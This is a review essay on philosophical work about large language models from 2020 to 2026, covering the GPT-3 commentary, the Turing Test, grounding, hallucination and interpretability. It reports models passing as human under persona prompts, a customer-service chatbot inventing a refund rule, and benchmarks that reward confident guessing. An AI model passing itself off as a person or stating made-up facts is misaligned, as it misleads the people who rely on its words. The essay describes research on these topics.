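# Minds and Machines and the philosophy of large language models, 2020 to 2025

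## 2020: Floridi and Chiriatti test GPT-3

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and often trained further to follow instructions. Philosophers disagree about whether LLMs understand or believe anything when they hold a conversation, draft an essay or answer an exam question. *Minds and Machines*, a Springer journal for artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science, has published a run of papers on the question. The first, in November 2020, was a short commentary by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti of IBM Italia on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model.

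Language models are a fairly small part of what the journal covers. Minds and Machines' *Aims and scope* lists subjects from knowledge representation to the philosophy of computer science and the ethics of AI, and invites critical responses to papers the journal has published. The journal is affiliated with the Society for Machines and Mentality, a learned society in the philosophy of AI. Mariarosaria Taddeo, who works on digital ethics and defence technologies at Oxford, has been editor-in-chief since 2016, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*. The journal regularly publishes special issues, including "What is a Computer?" (2018) and "Artificial Speakers" (2021), both listed in its *Volumes and issues*. It does not seem to have published one on LLMs. No special issue title up to 2022 mentions them, and the 2025 contents on the bibliography site researchr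 list papers on LLMs among articles on avatars, health apps and Occam's razor. The first papers of 2026 are not grouped under an LLM heading in dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 36* (2026) either. Ethics and Information Technology, another Springer journal, solicited papers for an LLM issue in its *Call for Papers* (2023).

The GPT-3 commentary appeared in a special issue on the Turing Test (volume 30, number 4). Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as the "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

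### How GPT-3 produces text

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Its training text contained hundreds of billions of words.

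A user types a prompt, and the network computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one token and adds it to the end, and the network runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) and so on. Raising a setting called the temperature, T, makes the program pick unlikely tokens more often. If the network gives a token the score s, the program picks it with a probability proportional to exp(s/T). When T is close to zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely token, and the text tends to be dull and repetitive.

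In this procedure, the prompt is just the beginning of a text, and nothing marks it as a question from somebody else. Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, illustrated this in Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), a symposium on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. If the prompt introduces a speaker as Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 continues as Sarah and speaks well of science, but if it introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 continues as Bob. Askell also described the model's new ability to pick up a task from an instruction and a few worked examples in the prompt, which often worked with no further training.

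### The mowed lawn

Floridi and Chiriatti's commentary, *GPT-3*, opens with the example of a lawn mowed by either Alice or Ambrogio, a robotic lawnmower. The two differ in body, internal processing and behaviour, yet nobody can infer with full certainty from the cut grass which of them mowed it. Floridi and Chiriatti describe this using the computing terms "reversible" and "irreversible". A process is reversible if its input can be determined from its output. A NOT gate is reversible, since an output of 0 can only have come from a 1. An exclusive-or gate is irreversible, since an output of 1 could have come from (0, 1) or (1, 0).

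Floridi and Chiriatti then treat questions in the same way, calling a question irreversible if its answer does not reveal whether the source is a human or a machine. They count questions of arithmetic ("2 + 2 = ?"), questions of fact (the capital of France) and yes-or-no questions ("do you like ice cream?") as irreversible, even when the answers are wrong. Other questions, such as how many feet fit in a shoe or what sorts of things one can do with a shoe, require understanding, and perhaps experience, of meaning and context. They call these semantic questions and hold that the answers could, at least in 2020, still reveal the source.

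The distinction has a practical use. Floridi was a judge in 2014 when some people announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing Test. He noticed that some human interrogators were wasting their turns. One, a BBC journalist, asked whether it believed in God and whether it liked ice cream, questions a machine could get through by tossing coins.

Floridi and Chiriatti allow that semantic questions may one day fail to distinguish machines from people too, because people increasingly arrange the world around what computers can process. To protect their position against this, they add that passing the Turing Test is "necessary but insufficient" for counting as intelligent, so a machine could pass without being intelligent. In their example, Ambrogio may mow a lawn as well as Alice does without being like her in any way.

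The lawn example implies that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for thinking. The paper gives no argument that passing is necessary, and this looks like the weaker of the two claims. A machine might think in a way that leaves it bad at passing for a person, an objection that Turing raised in 1950 and considered strong.

The clause reflects a thesis that Floridi had been developing since 2017, which can be called decoupling. It holds that AI separates successful problem-solving from any need for intelligence. On this view, how far machines will get is an open question about engineering, data and human ingenuity, not about intelligence or consciousness, and titles like "what computers cannot do" miss the point. To show how far the separation had gone, Floridi and Chiriatti gave GPT-3 the first four lines of a sonnet by Dante, and it continued the poem in Italian. In 1949 the surgeon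 Geoffrey Jefferson had declared that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Floridi and Chiriatti read Jefferson as caring about how the sonnet comes about, and on that reading the Dante continuation does not meet his condition. Floridi later developed decoupling into an account of AI as agency without intelligence.

### Three prompts

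Floridi and Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics. In the mathematics test, it correctly answered 6 when asked to solve x + 4 = 10. When they added zeros to make the equation x + 40000 = 100000, it answered 50000 instead of 60000.

To test whether GPT-3 could handle meaning, Floridi and Chiriatti typed "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?" GPT-3 continued with a dialogue in which a boy says he doesn't know and a man tells him ten. The boy asks how many inches are in a yard, the man again replies ten, and the boy asks why, in that case, anyone is asking about the shoe. Floridi and Chiriatti classed this as irrelevant language from a system that did not understand the request.

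The ethics prompt was "what do you think about black people?" GPT-3's continuation quoted a man who says they are fine but he does not want to be around them, then described an interview in which he admits to using a racial slur and sees little wrong with it. Floridi and Chiriatti concluded that the model reflected some of humanity's worst tendencies. They also reported that in further tests GPT-3 regularly "seems to endorse" stereotypes, but gave no figures.

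Floridi and Chiriatti print one output for each prompt and don't report how many attempts they made or what temperature they used. GPT-3 picks its tokens by sampling, so a second run could have produced quite different outputs, and it is hard to say whether the printed ones were typical. They also classify arithmetic questions as irreversible even when the answer is wrong, so the answer "50000" in the mathematics test cannot show what kind of thing produced it, only that GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic with large numbers.

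Floridi and Chiriatti considered GPT-3 an extraordinary piece of technology, but wrote that it is as intelligent, conscious or perceptive "as an old typewriter". They dismissed the idea that it is the beginning of a general artificial intelligence as "merely uninformed science fiction".

The commentary's last part, on consequences, depends very little on that verdict and has held up much better. Floridi and Chiriatti expected the mass production of good, cheap text to bring the biggest change to writing since the word processor. Writers would have less work of the old kind, and those who remained would need a new skill, "prompt & collate", which meant getting good drafts out of a model and combining them. The *Guardian* had just assembled an opinion piece this way from eight GPT-3 essays. Readers would often not know whether a person had written what they read, and mostly would not mind,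 just as they do not mind who mowed the lawn. Floridi and Chiriatti also foresaw "an immense spread of semantic garbage" as the cost of text fell towards nothing, from cheap novels to articles in predatory journals, along with more clickbait and more convincing disinformation, tailored to each reader's tastes. They suggested marking machine-made passages as a restorer marks the repairs to an ancient vase, and finding new ways to assign responsibility for what such systems write.

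### Blunt's reply

The most detailed answer to the three tests came from outside the journal. Blunt, in *Imitating Imitation* (2021), accepted the warnings about cheap text and went through the tests one at a time. (Sobieszek and Price would criticise them in the journal itself.)

Floridi and Chiriatti tested GPT-3's arithmetic with one sum, of a kind OpenAI had already shown the model was weak at. OpenAI had found that GPT-3 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers and got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, but only about 25% of four-digit sums and 10% of five-digit ones. Blunt found the three-digit results more interesting, because GPT-3 could not have looked the answers up. Of 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems, OpenAI found only two in the training data together with their answers. A smaller model with 13 billion parameters had managed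 only around 10% at three digits. Blunt took this to suggest that GPT-3 had formed some small internal model of arithmetic that nobody had designed it to have, and that this counts against Floridi and Chiriatti's claim that GPT-3 "does not do what it is not supposed to do". The figures make memorisation a poor explanation, but they don't show how the network got its answers, and a procedure that fails on most five-digit sums is at best a partial grasp of addition.

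Blunt's point about the shoe question is simpler and, I think a reader will agree, more damaging.

The prompt was all in lower case and ended in a stray quotation mark. On the web, a line that ends that way usually belongs to a story, so a text predictor should continue it as a story. Blunt had no access to GPT-3, but GPT-2 also wrote dialogue when given the same prompt. When Blunt rewrote the prompt as a question followed by the word "Answer", GPT-2 replied "One" and attributed the remark to H. L. Mencken. "One" is also not obviously the right answer, since Blunt's cat can fit all four feet into a shoe.

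The ethics output involves the same confusion about who is speaking. GPT-3 reported on a man with racist views, much as a journalist might, rather than stating those views in its own voice. Blunt had no doubt that language models pick up racism from their training text, and cited more systematic studies that show it, but this output was poor evidence for it.

Blunt also criticised the concept of reversibility itself, because nobody infers anything from a lawn "with full certainty", so hardly any real question is reversible on the strict definition. A good answer also proves little, because a user can steer a model towards it. After a few sample questions that all had the answer "One", GPT-2 also answered "One" to the shoe question, and then to a question about the number of months in a year. An interrogator can still weigh probabilities, and a reply of "seven" would make Blunt suspect a machine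 or someone joking.

Blunt's reply has its own limits. Its experiments are a handful of runs on a much weaker model. Blunt also conceded that GPT-3 would fail a proper Turing Test and that it had not understood what Floridi and Chiriatti wanted to ask. Their conclusion about GPT-3 could still be true, but Blunt showed that it does not follow from these outputs.

Philosophers' views of GPT-3 in 2020 varied more than Floridi and Chiriatti's comparison with a typewriter suggests. In the Daily Nous symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, David Chalmers saw "hints of general intelligence" in GPT-3 and was open to its being conscious, while Justin Khoo held that bots speak only in the sense that parrots do. Askell doubted that anyone could cleanly separate generalising to a new task from recombining old material. Regina Rini thought GPT-3 was a statistical abstraction of what millions of minds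 had written, neither a mind nor entirely a machine.

### After the failures

LLMs have long since overcome the arithmetic failure, and they now settle open problems in mathematics. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that it was found with Anthropic's model Fable 5. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a map in three variables that can be undone near every point but sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be undone everywhere. Checking the map takes minutes, but Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find one like it, because 1,329 coefficients have to cancel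 and a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

None of this refutes Floridi and Chiriatti by itself. They said that passing the Turing Test does not qualify a machine as intelligent, and they expected decoupling to continue. The counterexample fits their example of the mowed lawn, because nobody could tell from the formula whether a person or a machine had found it. The wider dispute also continues. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes people who think LLMs have passed the Turing Test but still deny that LLMs are intelligent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to old disagreements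 about the nature of language and cognition.

Floridi and Chiriatti wrote that impressive outputs mean "nothing" as regards true intelligence, but they counted failures as disqualifying. These positions are inconsistent under probability theory. If every intelligent machine would pass a test, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that a machine is intelligent, once it has passed, equals the probability beforehand divided by the overall probability of a pass. Passing therefore raises the probability of intelligence unless a pass was certain. Suppose the starting probability is 10%. A pass raises it to about 18% if half of all unintelligent machines would pass, but only to about 10.5% if 95% of them would. Defenders of decoupling are in effect assuming the second kind of case, which would still make success weak evidence of intelligence.

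GPT-3's failures still stand, though single trials with a stray quotation mark may be weak evidence. They don't apply to models that answer the same questions correctly. For those models, the typewriter comparison depends on the claim that a system working from statistical patterns has no understanding, which Floridi and Chiriatti had assumed before they began testing.

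## 2021 to 2023: Can a model learn meaning and truth from text?

In 2021 the journal published *Artificial Speakers*, an issue on machines that talk. It includes articles on robots that communicate things nobody intended and on people who conform to what a conversational assistant tells them. In January 2022 the journal published *What Might Machines Mean?*, in which Green and Michel ask whether a machine can do more than produce sentences.

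A speech act is something a speaker does by saying something, such as asserting, promising or warning. On an influential account that draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it, and to do so partly because the hearer recognises that intention. Green and Michel replace intentions with objectives, since some intentions seem to involve consciousness and objectives need not. They count a machine's internal representation as a belief under four conditions. The representation must have the form of a proposition, such as "the marble is in the bowl", and the system must treat it as matching how the world is. The system must also be complex and perceptive enough to have the concepts involved, so that it can tell marbles from dice and kumquats, and it must be able to draw inferences, for instance that the marble is not in the cup. Objectives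 have parallel conditions, except that the system treats them as ways the world should be changed.

A machine with objectives can then speak as a proxy, much as a tax official who writes to a taxpayer asserts and warns on behalf of the state of Missouri. Green and Michel imagine a German municipality that uses a system called Traffic I to photograph speeding cars and mail fines. Its letters convey information, but Traffic I asserts nothing because it has no objectives. They also imagine RobotCop, a patrol robot that questions drivers and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. RobotCop can assert and warn on behalf of the police.

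Green and Michel stipulate that RobotCop meets the conditions, and claim only that such a machine is technologically possible. Their account also covers only what the owner is already committed to. A customer-service bot that invents a refund rule goes beyond those commitments, and it isn't clear what speech act, if any, it has performed. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that commitments in speech hold between the speakers themselves, so making the owner responsible still leaves a gap in responsibility within the conversation.

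The hardest condition for a language model to meet is treating a representation as matching the world. Unlike RobotCop, which has cameras and a laser gun, GPT-3 had only text, much of it fiction, error or speculation.

### Which questions give a machine away

Sobieszek and Price (2022), in *Playing Games with AIs*, ask how far text alone can take such a system. They start from Floridi and Chiriatti's division between questions whose answers can reveal a machine and questions whose answers cannot, and turn it into a matter of degree. Borrowing from psychometrics, the science of measuring hidden traits by questionnaire, they define the informativity of a question by how much an answer changes the probability that the respondent is human. If human and machine are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

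P(human | answer) = P(answer | human) / [P(answer | human) + P(answer | machine)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a respondent is equally likely to be a human or a machine, and that 5% of humans and 90% of machines can answer an obscure trivia question. The probability that the respondent is human is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%, after a right answer, and 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%, after a wrong one. If 98% of humans and 99% of machines know the capital of France, a right answer to that question leaves the probability at 49.7%. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the average shift in probability is half the gap between the two percentages, or 42.5 percentage points for the obscure question and half a point for the capital.

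Floridi and Chiriatti had said that trivia and arithmetic questions were useless for telling people from machines. On this measure both can be very useful, because a machine may know too much or make a kind of mistake that people rarely make. Most people find 100000 − 40000 easy because of the zeros, so GPT-3's answer of 50000 was a clue that it came from a machine. Even yes-or-no questions can help. When Salvador Dalí appeared on the television quiz *What's My Line?* in 1957, he said yes to so many questions that a panellist asked whether he was a human being.

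How informative a question is depends on which people and which machines are being compared, so it can't be settled once and for all. Sobieszek and Price expected trivia questions to reveal later models as machines unless developers deliberately limited the models' memories. Telling a model to answer like an ordinary person might have the same effect more easily.

Sobieszek and Price share Blunt's objection to the 2020 prompts. They compare the method to searching the internet for a question and treating the next words on the page as somebody's answer. Blunt could test only GPT-2, but Sobieszek and Price examined GPT-3's probabilities and found that "one" became the most likely continuation once the prompt presented the shoe question as something to answer. They add that with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more possible 18-token outputs than atoms in the universe, so one sampled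 output reveals very little.

### Prediction, compression and three limits

Better prompts can show that a failure was avoidable, but no collection of failures shows what a model could never do. To identify such limits, Sobieszek and Price consider what prediction requires. No network could store a separate probability for every possible text, so it has to compress these probabilities by finding regularities. Prediction and compression are equivalent tasks, since a model that predicts text better can encode it in fewer bits. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token at 50% takes one bit and a token at 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

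Compression leads to generalisation when a short rule can replace a long list. There are about eight billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, but the rule for carrying digits takes a few lines, and a system that has found it can do sums it has never seen. Sobieszek and Price think something like this explains GPT-3's ability to write programs from descriptions. They also argue that the regularities a model learns need not be confined to grammar. Texts in two languages link "piccolo" with "small", and the mention of a mysterious murder makes the style of a detective story more likely. They therefore reject the common view that GPT-3 had syntax without semantics, or at least consider it useless for finding the model's limits.

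They propose three limits. The **regularity limit** is that a model cannot learn to give right answers that do not show up as regularities in language. The **priming limit** is that a prompt has to identify the question and the task using words alone. "When was Bernoulli born?" could refer to several mathematicians, but a longer prompt can specify which one. A model trained in 2020, however, has no memory of the 2022 Winter Olympics for a prompt to draw on, and no prompt could get GPT-3 to answer "as itself", because its training text contained nothing about GPT-3. Tasks that fall within these two limits are the "games" of the paper's title.

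Later systems can largely handle these two examples. Web search puts a report of the Olympics into the prompt, and developers train models to describe themselves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) quotes Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which was asked about its physical form and replied that it has none and is an artificial intelligence. Sobieszek and Price excluded further training when they stated the limit, so strictly speaking the example does not refute them. But the limit matters much less now that almost nobody uses a model without such training.

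The **modal limit** concerns truth, and is the most ambitious of the three. It holds that a model cannot reliably confine itself to what is true in the actual world. Sobieszek and Price give three reasons:

- Individual facts follow no general rule, so a model has to memorise them, and lossy compression blurs them.
- The instruction "answer truthfully" does not help, because "true" in a detective novel means true in the novel.
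- During training, nothing marks which texts describe the actual world, so the best strategy is to predict what is plausible.

Their example is the British politician John Prescott, who was born in Prestatyn in 1938. GPT-3 gave his birthplace as Hull, the city he represented in Parliament, and got his birth year slightly wrong.

### Hallucination

People now call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

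Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, should make errors of this kind even if every sentence in its training data is true. The proof turns the model into a classifier. Take a test set made half of true sentences from the training distribution and half of random false ones. Let E be the set of plausible false sentences and V the set of valid ones, and count a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model will produce any false sentence that passes this test with at least that probability, so a poor classifier is also a frequent source of falsehoods. The result is

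error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear again and again, and models rarely miss them.

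This is a precise version of the point about facts that don't compress. It also supports Sobieszek and Price's doubt that training only on factual writing would solve the problem. But they concluded that no statistical language generator could be consistently faithful to the world, whereas OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

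A model can decline at the right moments only if there is some sign that it is uncertain, such as giving three different dates for the same birthday. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

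Sobieszek and Price could reply that agreement shows only that a claim is common in the training text, so a popular myth would pass too. Some theoretical work on hallucination leaves out truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as a statement that the source documents could contain. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces something absent from Wikipedia, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

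The better answer to the modal limit is that developers keep training models after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and the people who give that feedback live in the actual world. Proof checkers and software tests also reject falsehoods, however plausible. So the modal limit seems roughly right for a model that has only learned to predict text, but too strong for the systems people use.

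Feedback can also amplify overconfident language, according to findings cited in *I-CALM* (2026). Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. On one such test OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If an error loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than t sure. Awarding t points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, sets the same threshold. At t = 0.75 an error loses three points. With that penalty stated, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models, scored below zero without the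 consistency check, so each would have done better by never answering. Changing the reward during training also helps. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Sobieszek and Price feared that plausible errors would accumulate, which they call the **modal drift hypothesis**. In one experiment, more than half the participants answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though most knew that the story is about Noah. People check what they hear against what they already believe, but they can miss a closely related substitute. GPT-3's error about Prescott is a substitute of this kind. Even readers who distrust machines would get no warning if the text appeared under a journalist's name. Later models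 would then train on the errors and produce more of them.

Sobieszek and Price give a mechanism and an example for this, but they don't measure whether public information is getting worse. Kalai and colleagues' result suggests that drift should affect facts about capital cities very little and obscure facts much more, because a fact that appears once in the training data could soon be outnumbered by false variants of itself. Sobieszek and Price repeat that Prescott was born in Prestatyn for the benefit of future AIs.

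### The octopus

Sobieszek and Price assumed that GPT-3 did not ground its words, meaning that it did not connect them to the things they refer to. The best-known argument for this comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies very well, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

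Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn the relation. In a stricter version of the thought experiment, a model gets English text and a huge collection of unlabelled photos, with nothing to connect the two. They hold that the model could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

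In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus*, Søgaard (2023) accepts that understanding words requires grounding but denies that anyone has to supply the connections between words and the world. Søgaard adds that the catapult and bear examples test experience rather than understanding, since many English speakers could not give advice on catapults either.

The main argument is based on the shape of the space in which a language model represents words. Each word is a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions, and words with similar uses lie close together. People who speak different languages still talk about much the same world, so the spaces for different languages have similar shapes. Programs can align these spaces to produce a bilingual dictionary without having seen any translated words, often with more than 85% precision. Models also arrange colour terms much as people perceive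 the colours, and the names of places much as the places lie on a map. If the space of words has the same shape as a space of perceptions, a program could in principle align those two as well.

Søgaard imagines a radio that receives only talk shows and has a one-pixel camera. It learns how colour words relate to each other from conversation and how colours relate to each other from the camera, then matches the two patterns. The matching would fail if the colours were evenly spaced on a sphere, because many rotations would fit equally well.

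Bender and Koller anticipated part of this. They wrote that if translation learned without parallel texts became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested it might instead show that accurate translation does not need understanding. This reply is consistent, but it makes it harder to say what evidence could count against their view.

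Søgaard also compared the language model BERT-Large, trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, with the image model ResNet152 in an experiment. Søgaard used a few randomly chosen pairs of images and words to fit a linear map from the image space to the word space, then tested where the map placed new images among 79,059 candidate words. The right word was among the nearest 100 in 68% of cases, compared with about 0.13% expected by chance. Larger language models did better.

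The result is striking, but it does not establish the thesis. The experiment used paired examples to fit the map, which the octopus lacks. ResNet152 had also learned from photos that people had sorted into named categories, so some of the structure of language was already in the image model. Finding the right word among the nearest 100 is also a lenient test of whether a model knows what "lemon" refers to. Søgaard does show that text contains far more information about the layout of the world than the octopus story suggests.

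Later evidence suggests the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies that found directions representing longitude and latitude inside the text model Llama 2. They also cite the finding of an "eye" representation that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face and to computer code that draws eyes.

A matching shape might still be a coincidence that only an outside observer could use. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what could make a model's vectors be about dogs, uranium or elections. As Beckmann and Queloz report it, they answer that a model's training history can do this, because training preserves internal states for what they do and so gives them functions, as natural selection gives a function to a heart. A state whose function is to represent dogs is then in error when a cat triggers it. A critic can still ask whether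 training on prediction selects for states that track dogs or states that track talk about dogs. The two differ wherever people repeat something false, which connects the question of meaning to the question of truth.

### Looking inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz think we should look inside a network to judge whether it understands, whereas the octopus and typewriter comparisons don't depend on what happens there. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of one thing. Understanding the state of the world means connecting things into facts and keeping track of changes. Principled understanding means finding a principle that unifies many facts.

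Their main example of a concept is a "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. Anthropic researchers found this one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks that activity into parts, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature therefore affects what the model says, rather than merely correlating with it. But Claude 3 Sonnet could process images, so the bridge feature cannot show what the model would have learned from text alone.

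Beckmann and Queloz illustrate principled understanding with "grokking". A network in training first memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, it abruptly starts getting new ones right, and measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time. This is close to the step from compression to generalisation that Sobieszek and Price had described without examining a network's internals.

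One reason for caution is that researchers still dispute how reliably sparse autoencoders recover the features a model uses. Bender and Koller could also accept all these findings and deny that they amount to understanding, because for them understanding means recovering what a speaker intends. Beckmann and Queloz themselves find crude shortcuts operating alongside the more sophisticated mechanisms, and recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task. For example, the same model might add numbers by a general rule but only guess at Adam Kalai's birthday.

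## 2024 to 2026: Imitation, belief, assertion and agency

From 2024, the journal's papers on LLMs mostly moved from the general question of whether models understand language to whether a model can pass for a person, hold a belief, vouch for a claim or act. A model could do one of these things and not another, and the evidence for each is different.

### Repeated questions

In *Epistemology Goes AI* (2024), de Araújo, de Almeida and Nunes worry that people increasingly use one digital tool to check what another has told them, and so have fewer independent ways of judging whether any of it is reliable. A user with no outside source can at least ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. The three propose an experimental method of this kind for GPT-3, with a single input, multiple outputs and ordered sets of propositions to compare.

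*Epistemology Goes AI* distinguishes consistency from coherence, drawing on coherence theories of truth and justification. A set of consistent outputs is no more informative than each output alone, and on the paper's account, a less informative set is less coherent. For example, if five witnesses describe different parts of the same accident and their accounts fit together, they support one another in a way that one witness repeating a sentence five times does not.

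GPT-3's outputs all come from one network, so they are more like the testimony of a single witness than that of several. A low temperature setting also makes the model's answers look consistent, whether or not they are accurate.

### Passing for a person

Restrepo Echavarría (2025) ran ten Turing Tests on ChatGPT-4, and the interrogators correctly identified the machine in nine. Coin-tossing would produce nine or more correct identifications with a probability of 11/1024, just over 1%. The interrogators said they recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the person's. Sobieszek and Price had expected later models to be recognisable because their answers would show too much knowledge.

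Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes both the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test and the claim that nobody had yet carried out a minimally serious one. With a sample this small, nine identifications out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

The number of players also matters. In Turing's three-player format, an interrogator who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. In the two-player format, the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine, so a fair assessment must also measure how often interrogators mistake people for machines. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a two-player game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when it was a bot.

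Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used the three-player format and got the opposite result to Restrepo Echavarría. They released their study in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. After five minutes of conversation, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time. A replication extended the conversations to fifteen minutes. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

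The successful models had a "persona" prompt, which told them to play a character with a particular way of writing. Without it, GPT-4.5's success rate fell to 36% and Llama's to 38%. GPT-4o, an older model used as a baseline, scored 21%, slightly below the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. If ChatGPT-4 fooled interrogators at GPT-4o's rate, it would have about a 35% chance of fooling at most one interrogator in ten games. Restrepo Echavarría's result is therefore roughly what Jones and Bergen's figures would predict for a model of that generation.

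Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. If they had seen no difference between it and a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so they evidently noticed a difference and took it for a sign of humanity. Bergen attributes the models' success to humanlike mistakes rather than displays of knowledge, and thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead of intelligence.

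Bergen also suggested that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later experiment counts against this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as the human participants and had it write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The games were in Finnish and had no time limit. They ran from 30 to 100 minutes, so judges in most of them probably had far longer than five minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would beat chance, because Finnish is scarce in training data and its everyday form differs a lot from the written one.

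The judges did no better than chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which gives an identification ratio (right minus wrong, divided by the total) of 0.03. Judges who relied on language did worst, with a ratio of −0.35 over 58 judgements, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Judges did best when they asked questions that targeted known features of LLMs, with a ratio of 0.29, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

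The study had only 36 games and counted a failure to find a significant difference as a pass. Its data are also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as wrong. Other recent experiments had mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a group test with 17 people and 19 LLMs, participants still sometimes took models for humans, but human traits remained partly recognisable. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including conversation, word association and image captioning, and found the gap narrowing but not closed.

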